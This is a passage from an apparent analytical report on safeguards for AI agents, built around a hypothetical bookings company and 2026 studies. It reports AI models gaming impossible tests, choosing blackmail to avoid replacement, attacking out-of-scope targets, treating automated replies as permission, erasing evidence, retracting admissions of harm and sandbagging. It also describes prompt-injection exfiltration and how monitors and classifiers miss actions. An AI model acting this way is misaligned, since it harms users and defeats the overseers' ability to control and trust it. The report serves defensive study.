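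An experiment on cheating also needs a reliable way to count it. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) provides one by altering programming tasks so that no honest solution can pass the tests. For example, the written instructions might ask for a list in ascending order while the test accepts only descending order. Any model that passes must have cheated, so nobody has to judge its intentions. Frontier models frequently cheated on these tasks, and stronger models generally cheated more. This trend is evidence against the idea that cheating is mostly misunderstanding, since stronger models should understand instructions better. It doesn't refute the idea, because stronger models are also better at finding ways to cheat, and a weak model that finds none will appear honest.

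The design's impossible task is a drawback for testing clarity because it creates the kind of pressure that seems to have driven the Hugging Face attack. A high rate may therefore reflect the lack of an honest way to finish, rather than an unclear constraint. A remedy is to run the same wordings with and without an accepted way to report that the task is impossible.

Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests of June 2025 concerned more serious conduct. They placed models in fictional situations where they faced replacement, and some models reasoned about how to prevent it and chose blackmail. Explicit instructions against harmful behaviour did not eliminate the blackmail, and Anthropic concluded that such instructions are not a reliable safeguard. Ignorance is a weak explanation, since a capable model should already know that its employer would object to blackmail. But the scenarios were rather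 theatrical, and a model may have taken them for a story in which it was meant to play the villain.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem has persisted in newer models, though much of that evidence consists of single cases. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports on a METR study in which an Anthropic agent exploited a loophole despite instructions not to cheat or use workarounds. In the same study, an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software and added code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer. These cases show that an explicit instruction can fail, but not how often it fails or how much more often the agents would have cheated without it. Measuring the instruction's effect requires running the same tasks with and without it.

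### What AISI told GPT-6 Astra

AISI ran both versions on GPT-6 Astra. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. They modelled these on the real incidents of the summer, but nothing in the test was connected to the internet, and other AI models made up the response to every command. They tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack a public software project to reach its target (a supply-chain attack). As in AISI's July exercise, the developer's cyber filters were off.

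GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Only a small part of the experiment involved attacks that defied an explicit ban, though the headline suggests that these attempts did.

In the runs behind the 29.2%, the instructions did list certain networks as in scope, and the public internet was not among them. One sample prompt that Souly and colleagues reproduce also lists the agent's own network and the machine that kept the score as out of scope. The internet is not on that list either. A sensible reader would conclude that it was off limits, because permission to attack two networks doesn't extend to anyone else's. But an agent could justify attacking it by arguing that the operator would have listed it as out of scope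 if it were forbidden.

The researchers then added one line: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." They tested it on the ten scenarios where Astra had most often gone wrong in early trials. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (about 8%). This cut the attack rate by about 84%, a fall far too large to be chance. With so few runs, the true rate with the added line could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%, and the range is probably wider because each scenario was used several times.

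This is good evidence that most of Astra's attacks in these scenarios depended on a gap in the wording. It is weaker evidence that Astra had misunderstood the scope, because its reasoning often discussed the scope and it sometimes attacked after classifying the target as outside it. Its justifications included claims that the attack was harmless by design, that nothing explicitly forbade it, and that no other route was left. An agent that justifies an action by the lack of an explicit ban has usually noticed that the action might be off limits.

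A gap in the list cannot explain the four attacks under the clearer wording. The added line made clear what the rule covered, but not that the rule held even if the exercise could not be solved without breaking it. Testing a version that adds this point would show whether the remaining attacks came from the weight Astra gave to finishing. Adding a permitted way to give up would test the same explanation by reducing the pressure to finish.

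Astra's requests for permission reveal a second gap. In the same ten scenarios, it asked the operator at least once about a specific action in 82% of runs. Nobody was there to answer, so the software sent its standard reply, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. We would want an agent that was unsure of its authority to ask, but not to treat an automatic reply as consent. However, an operator who sends that reply to an agent asking whether it may attack a stranger hasn't set a clear limit either. The obvious next experiment is to reply "no", or to have the software say that no one is available and that silence is not approval.

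GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission, yet they attacked less, so how often a model asks does not measure how well it respects limits. The three models also faced the same kinds of instructions, so wording alone cannot explain the differences between them. But some of the gap may be due to skill. Runs often ended because a model used up its budget before completing an early step, such as creating an account. A model that was willing to attack but bad at these early steps would have scored as better behaved. The comparison with GPT-5.5 also uses fewer scenarios.

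Most runs opened with a summary of many hours of failed work, as if the agent were resuming a long job. This may have encouraged desperate measures, but Souly and colleagues also saw unsanctioned behaviour in scenarios without such a summary. They had selected those scenarios because they elicited such behaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rates with and without a summary are not comparable.

### What else a clearer rule might change

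All of these experiments rely on the assumption that clearer wording affects behaviour by making the constraint clearer. The wording might also affect behaviour by giving the model information about its situation.

A company that writes a precise prohibition probably cares whether the agent obeys it, so the agent might stop because it expects that somebody may be watching. The bookings company could test this by adding a statement that staff review every command to half of the runs with each wording, and a neutral sentence of the same length to the other half. Suppose the statement about review cut deletions under the vague rule from 40% to 12%. The fall to 10% under the clear rule would then be much weaker evidence of better understanding. If the statement made no difference, the company could almost entirely rule out this explanation.

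There is some evidence that a model's answers depend on its audience. When Anthropic interrupted the replays of the Mythos 5 incident to ask about possible real-world harm, the model acknowledged it 13% of the time in ordinary answers and 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that operators would not read. These figures only cover what the model admitted, and a model may change what it says without changing what it does. They are still a good reason to measure the effect of being watched rather than assume there is none.

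*Evaluation awareness*, a model's belief that it is being tested, can also bias the results in either direction. A model that suspects a test may behave well in order to pass, so a clear rule in a contrived setting could make the safeguard look better than it is. Or the model may conclude that its actions can't hurt anyone and break a rule it would have followed in real work. Astra sometimes cited its simulated surroundings as a reason to attack, and Gemini's suspicion that the shutdown message was a puzzle may have had a similar effect.

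Better simulations help, but they cannot be relied on to remove the problem. Souly and colleagues gave the model simulating the environment simple tools for details it often got wrong, and let it correct errors that Astra had spotted, but Astra still found some. Real systems can also contain revealing clues. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

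To account for evaluation awareness, it is better to vary the realism of the setting separately from the clarity of the rule than to discard every run in which the model mentions a test. The model may be more likely to mention a test when its reasoning already favours breaking the rule, so discarding those runs could bias the sample. If the clear wording cuts violations by about the same proportion in an obvious simulation and in a convincing one, evaluation awareness probably isn't responsible for the effect. If it cuts them only in the obvious simulation, the company has learned only how the agent behaves in a recognisable test.

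Training can spoil a test in much the same way, because a model that has practised on a scenario may have learned the right response to it without learning to respect constraints in general. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which of its tests it had built after training, and how one of them, which offers the model a tempting chance to misbehave, was related to training and to the Hugging Face incident. It also added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The best check is to use new scenarios and wordings written after training has finished.

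Researchers usually try to understand the remaining violations through the reasons the model gave, but the model may have invented those reasons. Astra once declared a string fake, claiming that it had 63 characters instead of 64, when it had 64. When Mythos 5 had admitted some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and claimed that the environment was certainly simulated, although nothing about the environment had changed. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. An automated monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the original incident, because it concluded from that reasoning that no real harm was taking place.

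An experimenter can test an agent's stated reason by removing it. If the agent says that nothing forbids an action, the experimenter can forbid it, as the added line about scope did for Astra. Attacks became much rarer, so the missing prohibition mattered in most runs, whether Astra was genuinely unsure of the limit or was using the gap as an excuse. If an agent says that it had no other way forward, the experimenter can provide one. Anthropic did this with the internal research model whose target had shut down, by telling it that it could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. From the point where the model discovered the shutdown, it gave up within four turns every time, but from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The lack of an exit evidently explained much of the model's behaviour at first,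 and less once it had put effort into another route.

The length of a test also matters, because the effect of a clear limit can start to fade almost at once. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 scope reminders, the model stopped 55% of the time when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, and 45% when two turns did. Without a reminder it never stopped. An experiment that ended one turn after the clear wording would have overstated the effect on a long job. The bookings company should therefore state its rule at the start, let the agent work for as long as it normally would, and then give it an opportunity to break the rule.

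None of these refinements deals with an adversary that recognises the experiment and complies until it is over. Such a model could break vague rules and keep clear ones to convince its overseers that it only needed better wording. Its results might be identical to those of a compliant agent, and more runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting the false conclusion.

Researchers can make this strategy harder by hiding opportunities to break the rules in ordinary work, at unpredictable times, with a barrier to stop the model if it takes one. They can also check whether their test would detect a model using this strategy. In an *auditing game*, one team prepares models that conceal something and another team tries to identify them. AISI has used such a game to assess ten methods of detecting *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Researchers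 could do the same for rule-breaking by training a model to respect clear constraints only while it believes it is being tested. If the wording experiment failed to detect that model, a clean result for the bookings agent would not rule out an adversary. Detecting it would be more encouraging, but a real adversary might hide in ways the model's builders had not thought of.

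## Choosing safeguards for each kind of agent

The bookings company has to protect its live database before it knows whether its agent will make an honest mistake, break a rule to finish a job, or follow an attacker's planted text. Experiments can show which of these is most likely, but that may change with a new model or the next file the agent opens. The company therefore needs to know how well each safeguard would work in all three cases, and how much useful work it would prevent.

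### Four ways a safeguard can work

Notices and barriers are meant to prevent a violation. *Detection* means finding one as it happens or afterwards, for example through an alarm or a review of the agent's log. A *limit on damage* makes a violation less harmful without preventing it. Examples are a spending cap, a backup, and a day's delay before a deletion becomes final.

| Safeguard | Compliant agent | Agent that knowingly breaks the rule | Adversary |
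|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Prevents most violations, if the agent reads it and sees that it applies | Helps if the agent was relying on a gap in the wording, or if the notice offers a permitted way out | Prevents almost nothing, and may show what is worth attacking |
| Barrier | Stops the mistake, but an unexplained block may look like a fault to fix | Stops the routes it covers, though the agent may look for others | Stops the routes it covers until the adversary finds a gap |
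| Detection | Finds mistakes easily, since the agent has no reason to hide them | Finds open violations, and may deter an agent that expects to be caught or teach it to conceal | Works only while the adversary cannot predict, avoid or alter it |
| Limit on damage | Makes many mistakes recoverable | Does the same, if the agent cannot remove the limit | Caps some losses, but the adversary may attack the limit first |

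Limits on damage depend least on which kind of agent the company has, but they cover only some harms. A backup can restore a deleted table, but it can't undo a stranger's copying of card details. The backup must also be out of the agent's reach, and PocketOS's agent could reach its backups.

Some safeguards work in more than one way. A refusal that includes an explanation is both a barrier and a notice. A monitor that blocks commands it classifies as dangerous is both a barrier and a detector, so it can miss some dangerous commands and block some safe ones.

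### Limits that programs may ignore

Operating systems have offered both advisory and enforced limits for decades. If two programs write to the same file at once, they can corrupt it, for example when new mail arrives while a mail reader is updating the mailbox. On Linux, a program can use flock() to mark a file as in use. According to the Linux man-pages' *flock(2)*, this lock is only advisory, and a program that has permission to write to the file can ignore it. The lock works as long as every program that uses the file checks for it.

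*Mandatory File Locking For The Linux Operating System*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, says that all programs would honour advisory file locks in a perfect world, but that a lot of code is poorly written. The designers of System V, an early version of Unix, therefore introduced mandatory locks, which the operating system enforces by refusing conflicting writes. They meant these locks to guard against careless programs rather than malicious ones.

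Linux used to support mandatory file locks, which the kernel enforced. The documentation warned that timing faults made them unreliable, and that a runaway program could cause serious disruption by locking crucial files. Hardly anyone used them. Layton's *fs: remove mandatory file locking support* removed them from the kernel in 2021 but left the advisory locks. For programs that cooperate, an advisory lock that they all check can be better than an unreliable mandatory lock that lets one faulty program block the rest. Neither kind was much use against an intruder, who has to be kept out with file permissions.

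Websites have a similar notice, a file named robots.txt that lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone. The standard for it, *RFC 9309* from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds, "These rules are not a form of access authorization." A site owner who wants to keep a page private needs a password or something like it. Listing the page in robots.txt could even help an intruder, since anyone can read the file.

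*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) describes an experiment with four versions of the file on one institution's website, ranging from no meaningful restrictions to a complete ban on certain bots. Scrapers obeyed some directives and not others. A bot that visits a forbidden page may never have fetched the file, so the visit alone does not prove defiance. The site's log can show whether the bot fetched the file first. If it did, it had received the rule, though its software may not have taken the rule into account.

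### Writing a constraint an agent can recognise

Even a rule that sounds precise can leave a lot undecided. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) gives the example of a brief for an agent that tests a client's websites. The agent may test every subdomain of example.com, using only two types of web request, both of which normally read data without changing it. It may make up to 10,000 requests and send its reports only to the operator's dashboard. But a subdomain could lead to servers that another company runs, and a permitted page could redirect the agent to a different domain. In the example, the agent may request the permitted page but may not follow the redirect.

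To settle such questions in advance, David and colleagues turn the brief into a contract that software can check. It specifies which targets are in scope, which actions are allowed, which are forbidden, how much the agent may use, and who may receive the results. An action has to pass all five checks, which take into account what the agent has already done. If the contract allows 10,000 requests, for example, the 10,001st fails.

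An agent also needs to know what it may do with each thing in scope. Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, point out that a file can be relevant to a task even if the agent shouldn't edit it. Their "boundary contracts" sort files into those the agent may edit, those it may only inspect, those the task requires it to deal with, and those it must leave alone. They gave a coding agent 40 maintenance tasks from a real company's software, once with a contract and once without. With contracts, edits outside the expected set fell from 56 to 22, and fully acceptable results rose from 9 to 18.

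The contracts might have reduced extra edits just by helping the agent find the right files. Eun and colleagues therefore looked at 21 tasks where the agent edited at least one of the same files in both runs, and extra edits still fell from 29 to 9. This is promising evidence that stating permissions helps, but it comes from a single codebase with one run per condition. Unnecessary edits are also not always forbidden, and some of the remaining failures occurred because the contract was too narrow.

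*Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) tested agents on small tasks, with and without a contract. No agent left its scope in any of the 64 runs, so the contract had no violations to prevent. It did make the work easier to review. Of 90 paired scores from reviewers, 62 favoured the work done under a contract and none favoured the work done without one. The contract required the agent to give a reason for each changed file and to state what it had not done, which would also help someone looking for violations.

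Larger effects appear where agents are prone to do too much. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared otherwise identical tasks with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, went beyond its task in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. Qu and colleagues caution that an agent given such a statement may only match its actions against the text instead of working out where the boundary lies, which is a problem for a benchmark meant to measure judgement. The bookings company might still welcome the lower rate, but an agent that only consults the list has no guidance on a server the list leaves out. The rule should therefore specify how to treat anything unlisted, as the line AISI added for GPT-6 Astra did.

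An agent can leave a clearly stated scope when it can't finish its task otherwise. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 security tasks that an agent could complete only by leaving the scope. Eight models stayed in scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs, or 38.1% to 95.6% after correcting for an AI judge that flagged too many violations. The model that stayed in scope most often could solve only 12% of the tasks when nothing was forbidden, so it may often have lacked the skill to break the rule. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 make a fairer comparison because both were skilled. They stayed in scope in 70.0% and 34.4% of runs, respectively.

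Caldwell and colleagues wrote each scope statement both as a casual message and as a formal document with headings, and found no consistent difference. They conclude that "formal wording is not an enforcement mechanism". A separate weakness of the example prompt they reproduce is that it asks the agent to write down only the secret code it recovers, so an agent that respects the scope has nothing to submit. In 46 runs across the benchmark, an agent obtained the code by forbidden means but never submitted it. The researchers often saw agents realise only then that they had left the scope, and look for a permitted solution. This is a reason to repeat the rule at the server as well as in the opening instructions.

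With all this in mind, the bookings company might write:

> You may read and change anything in staging. The server bookings-live holds real customers' bookings. You may read its settings, but do not change anything on it, even if you cannot finish the update otherwise. Treat any system not named here as off limits. If you cannot tell which server an address belongs to, ask the on-call engineer and wait for a person to answer; an automatic reply is not permission. If nobody answers, stop and report the update as unfinished, which is an acceptable result.

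Every statement in this has to be true, and the company has to update it when it moves a server. A false description can undo a good rule, as happened when Anthropic wrongly said there was no internet access. There also has to be an on-call engineer, because an agent that gets no answer and has no permitted way to stop is back under the pressure that the rule was supposed to relieve.

If the agent tries to change the live server anyway, the refusal should say that a rule blocked the change. A compliant agent that sees "Connection failed" may try to repair the connection. A better message would be "Agents may not change bookings-live. This is a company rule, not a fault. Do not try another route", followed by the engineer's contact details. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working example, in which an AI classifier reviews Claude Code's riskier actions in place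 of the user. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path without working around the block. In case the agent doesn't accept this, the software also counts the blocks. After three in a row, or 20 in total, it stops the agent and calls in a person, or ends the run if nobody is there.

Sometimes the rule is wrong, and an agent needs a file that the contract protects. Eun and colleagues list three possible responses: the agent must stay inside the boundary, may ask a person or another agent to extend it, or may extend it alone and record why. The last might be enough for a documentation file that anyone can restore, but for a live database it would turn the barrier back into a notice that doesn't prevent access.

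### What to publish and what to keep private

An explanation that helps a compliant agent may also help an attacker, so giving notice conflicts with keeping secrets. The conflict is smaller when a barrier has no gaps. In the first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the agent ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude was not aware that it was in a sandbox. This was probably harmless for a compliant agent, because the user's other files were absent and there was no forbidden route to recognise. A hidden limit becomes a problem when it has a gap, because an agent that comes across the gap cannot tell that it is leaving its scope.

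Where barriers are incomplete, the company can publish the rule but keep private how it detects violations. It can tell the agent that it must not change the live server and that staff review its commands, without revealing which commands raise an alarm. A compliant agent needs only the rule, and an adversary would learn from it that the database is valuable, which it would probably have guessed.

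The private part must not forbid more than the public part does. *ScopeBench* handles this well. Its AI judge works from a detailed list of forbidden actions that the agent never sees, but Caldwell and colleagues tie every prohibition to a clause in the agent's instructions. Without that link, a compliant agent could fail for breaking a rule it was never given.

An undisclosed check can become something agents search for, as it did for those that attacked Hugging Face. An adversary may also discover how the check works by trial and error, so it is safer if detection doesn't depend on keeping those details secret.

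Auto mode doesn't depend heavily on secrecy, since users can list its default rules, including more than 20 for actions to block. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the material it has read. An agent that has convinced itself that an action is justified therefore can't pass its argument to the classifier, and text planted in a file doesn't reach the classifier directly. When Anthropic tried including this material, the classifier did worse at catching overeager actions.

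To test how its agent treats real customers, the company may need the agent to believe that invented customers are real. But if the company also gives the agent false information about its limits, it can cause the violation that the test is meant to measure. The company can avoid most of this problem by inventing the customers and their bookings while telling the agent the truth about what it can access and what it may do. The company also needs a barrier that still works if the agent misbehaves.

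Anthropic did something comparable with people in a study described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. The researchers changed the text of one approval request to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run whatever the tester clicked, so the deception was confined to the text on the screen. Such deception is harder to contain with models, because a model that has met many staged settings has some reason to suspect that a real one is staged too.

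### How developers and researchers divide the work

Anthropic groups the risks from its agents by source: users who misuse them, models that misbehave, and outside attackers. For all three, it first limits what the agent can reach, and only then tries to influence what the model does.

In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among routine steps, an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so a model that defers to its user had little reason to treat it as unauthorised. Anthropic concluded that only limits on outgoing connections and on access to the credentials would have stopped the transfer.

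Those limits can also have gaps. Cowork blocked most outgoing connections but had to allow one to Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a planted file could use this connection to send a user's documents to someone else's account. The barrier checked the destination, as designed, but not whose account would receive the data. Anthropic now treats permission to reach an address as permission to do everything possible there, and it has narrowed what Cowork may send.

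Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Claude Code used to ask its users before most risky actions, and Anthropic found that they approved 93% of the requests, a figure that reached 97% by August 2026. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. In the study with paid testers, which is more direct evidence, the testers rejected the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers guarding their own systems may do better, but the gap between the testers and auto mode is large.

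When designing auto mode, Anthropic considered four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve, such as by using a password it happened to find. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes because the company had real examples of both. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. With so few overeager examples, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

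In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Agents make much the same mistake about their own authority.

The evidence on how well safeguards work against adversaries is harder to interpret. An outside company tested auto mode with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. But the attacks had been optimised against an older model and did not adapt to auto mode, and most defences look better against fixed attacks than against adaptive ones. Separately, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, made synthetic attacks on the classifier, which missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

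Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves, even though it found that reviewers miss most dangerous commands. But reviewing one important change a day is different from answering the fiftieth request of an afternoon. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval and only 3% of its requests to run individual commands, which suggests that they pay attention when a decision seems important.

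In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos after Anthropic's July disclosure, McKerchar recommends a similar order. He puts fixed technical controls first and treats system prompts and model guardrails as useful extra layers. He also notes that authorising an agent to attack one target does not restrict it to that target.

Academic designs are less explicit about what they are defending against. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 systems that let users set permissions for AI agents. Ten assume the agent is benign but fallible, meaning it may misread something or follow planted instructions, and six state no threat model. This category combines honest mistakes with attacks by outsiders, but leaves out agents that recognise a limit and cross it anyway. The paper reports that all but one of the systems assume both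 the agent and its provider are benign.

These assumptions matter less where enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Twelve of the systems enforce permissions through fixed code or by asking the user, and fixed code could also stop kinds of agent that its designers didn't consider. The strongest example is the monitor proposed by David and colleagues. They prove that it keeps an agent within its contract whatever the agent intends, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the monitor identifies the action correctly. The proof doesn't protect against a badly written contract, and a designer who expects only honest mistakes might not check whether actions can bypass the monitor, so the missing threat models are still a weakness.

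Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most relied on frequent requests for approval, with an AI reviewer as the main alternative. When they set Claude's chatbot to "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking, and explained that it had inferred permission from the prompt. A draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably have expected it to block unapproved actions rather than rely on the model's judgement.

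### Choosing between a notice and a barrier

Suppose the bookings company can afford only one new safeguard. A clear notice would prevent 90% of the loss from accidents and none of the loss from hostile acts. A barrier around the live database would prevent 60% of the accidental loss and 70% of the hostile loss. The barrier would prevent less of the accidental loss because it covers only the database, while the notice also covers mistakes elsewhere, such as emailing real customers from staging.

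Count the average accident as a loss of 1 and the average hostile act as a loss of 10, and let *h* be the chance that a damaging attempt is hostile. The expected loss per attempt is then

with the notice: 0.1(1 − *h*) + 10*h*

with the barrier: 0.4(1 − *h*) + 3*h*

The notice and the barrier have equal expected losses when 0.3(1 − *h*) = 7*h*, which gives *h* = 0.3/7.3, or about 4.1%. If 1% of attempts are hostile, the notice is better, with an expected loss of about 0.20 against 0.43. If 10% are hostile, the barrier is better, with an expected loss of 0.66 against 1.09.

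The break-even point depends heavily on how much worse a hostile act is than an accident. If it does 100 times as much damage, the barrier is better once hostility exceeds about 0.4%. If it does the same damage, the figure is 30%. The 30% figure applies to an agent that ignores the notice in order to finish its task but does no more harm than a mistaken agent would. A company that fears only this kind of violation has less reason to choose the barrier than one that fears an attacker.

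The company is unlikely to know *h* precisely, but it may be able to use both safeguards. At the break-even point, either safeguard alone leaves an expected loss of about 0.51. If they fail independently on accidents, using both reduces this to about 0.16. Even if the barrier stops no accident that the notice would have missed, the loss falls to about 0.22. A notice also takes little work to add and makes a log easier to interpret, since there are fewer innocent explanations for an agent that tries to change the live database after reading a clear rule against it.

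Barriers usually have drawbacks. If this one also prevents useful work worth 0.3 per attempt, the break-even chance of hostility doubles to about 8%. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the machine can't run inside the sandbox. When Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the part that interacts with the user outside the virtual machine. The isolation also prevented customers' security software from monitoring the agent, which made detection harder.

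People who find a barrier too inconvenient may remove it. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of the users of its command-line version have written rules that let some commands through automatically. A looser barrier may therefore protect more than a strict one that people disable. The bookings company could give its agent a read-only account on the live database, so the agent could investigate a failed update and an engineer would make any changes. A hijacked agent could still copy customers' details through that account, so the company would also have to restrict which records the agent can read and where it can send them.

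## How far a good record justifies trust

The bookings company's agent has repaired 3,000 failed updates in staging without touching the live database, and the manager in charge wants to give it more access. A compliant agent working with well-labelled servers would produce that record, but so would an adversary waiting for more access. The record gives the manager some reason to extend access if the agent is compliant, but almost none if it is an adversary.

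### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Let *p* be the chance that the agent breaks the rule in any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of no violations in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The company wants to know the highest rate that could still plausibly have produced a clean record. By convention, "plausibly" means with a chance of at least 5%, so the company has to solve

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

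Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 3,000 runs it gives 3/3,000, or 0.1%, as the 95% upper bound on the rate. An agent with a higher rate would have broken the rule at least once in more than 95% of test series of this length. This doesn't mean that the rate is 0.1%, or that there is a 95% chance it is lower. The record is therefore compatible with about 100 deletions over the next 100,000 repairs. To show the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 clean runs.

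Even this modest conclusion depends on the runs being independent and on the company noticing violations when they happen. If the 3,000 runs were 30 different repairs done 100 times each, and the agent tends to handle the same repair in the same way, they may provide little more evidence than 30 runs would. The bound would then be nearly 10%. If the company's reviewers catch only half of the violations, the bound doubles to 0.2%. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour in July and OpenAI's realisation that its own models had carried out the attack. Any record OpenAI compiled during that week would have looked better than it should have.

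Future jobs also have to resemble the trials, and a new tool can break this condition even if the agent is compliant. Suppose a company connects the agent to its billing system, which 5% of future jobs will use. The clean runs still limit the violation rate to 0.1% for the other 95% of jobs, but the rate for billing jobs could in principle be as high as 100%. The overall bound rises to 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%. Nobody would expect an agent that had behaved well in staging to break the rules in every billing job, but that is because they judge the two kinds of work to be similar, which the count of clean runs doesn't show.

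Finally, a good record justifies trust only if the agent doesn't choose when to misbehave. A model that broke the rule at random in 1 run out of 10,000 would get through 3,000 runs cleanly about 74% of the time, but a long enough test would probably expose it. A model that waits for wider access before doing anything wrong would get through 3,000 runs, or 3 million, cleanly. The record is also no evidence of how the agent would respond to an outsider's instructions if nobody planted any in the 3,000 repairs.

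### Typical jobs and determined testers

To learn about a compliant agent, a company needs trials that resemble the agent's ordinary work, including the long and tedious jobs. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured the kind of behaviour shown by the long-running model that posted its result on GitHub, and OpenAI concluded that a test should match real use in both the mix of jobs and their length. Its later system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour, made by simulating OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Wang and colleagues point out that the value of such evidence depends on whether the simulation covers the conditions of real use and whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates.

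The company should also count *near misses*, the runs in which something almost went wrong. Suppose that in 60 of the 3,000 repairs, or 2%, the agent connected to the live server, saw the banner and disconnected. The banner worked all 60 times, which puts an upper bound of about 5% on its failure rate, and 5% of 2% is 0.1%, the same bound as before. Counting the near misses therefore doesn't make the agent look safer or more dangerous overall, but it shows that the clean record depends on the banner, and that removing the banner might lead to a violation in about 1 run in 50.

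OpenAI tested its new safeguards by putting the long-running model back into situations where it had previously misbehaved. A new monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions the monitor missed to be of low severity. In one missed action, the model tried to clear some stuck processes with a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine. A count of actual harm would omit this attempt, although the command never ran only because it timed out. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi argues that an attempt should count as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard prevents it or the model strategically abandons it. That is the right rule for estimating what an agent would do with fewer safeguards.

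Typical jobs are a poor test of a defence against an adversary, who will look for untypical ones. The company instead needs testers who know how the defence works and change their approach when an attempt fails. OpenAI now continuously has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside its research systems, escape security boundaries, or contact agents they should be unable to reach, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

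If 3,000 attacks fail, then by the rule of three the success rate is below about 0.1% for attacks drawn from the same collection. But an attacker isn't limited to that collection, and their next idea may work every time. It is more useful to report the testers' effort, for example that four skilled testers who had the full design spent three weeks and did not get in. That gives the company some idea of how much effort an attack would take, which it can compare with what the attacker would gain.

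A low accident rate does not imply a low attack success rate, or the reverse. An accident rate is a share of ordinary jobs, while an attack success rate is a share of attempts by a particular group of attackers. For example, one agent might break the rule in 0.01% of ordinary jobs but give in to 60% of attacks, while another breaks it in 2% of jobs but gives in to only 1% of attacks. In a month with 10,000 jobs and 10 attacks, the first would have about one accident and give in to about six attacks. The second would have about 200 accidents and would probably withstand every attack.

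OpenAI's system card reports tests of prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, prompts that users write to make a model do what it would normally refuse, under "Robustness", and tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and warnings under "Alignment". One set of results can get worse while the other stays much the same. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi goes through the system card for two models that OpenAI released in November 2026. Both performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving agents' work, but OpenAI found that they resisted jailbreaks less well and had to adjust what they would refuse. A customer who looked only at the alignment results would have missed the drop in jailbreak resistance.

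### Checking the barrier and the restraint separately

If the agent never tries to reach the live database, nobody learns whether the barrier around it works. For a violation to happen, the agent has to try and the barrier has to fail:

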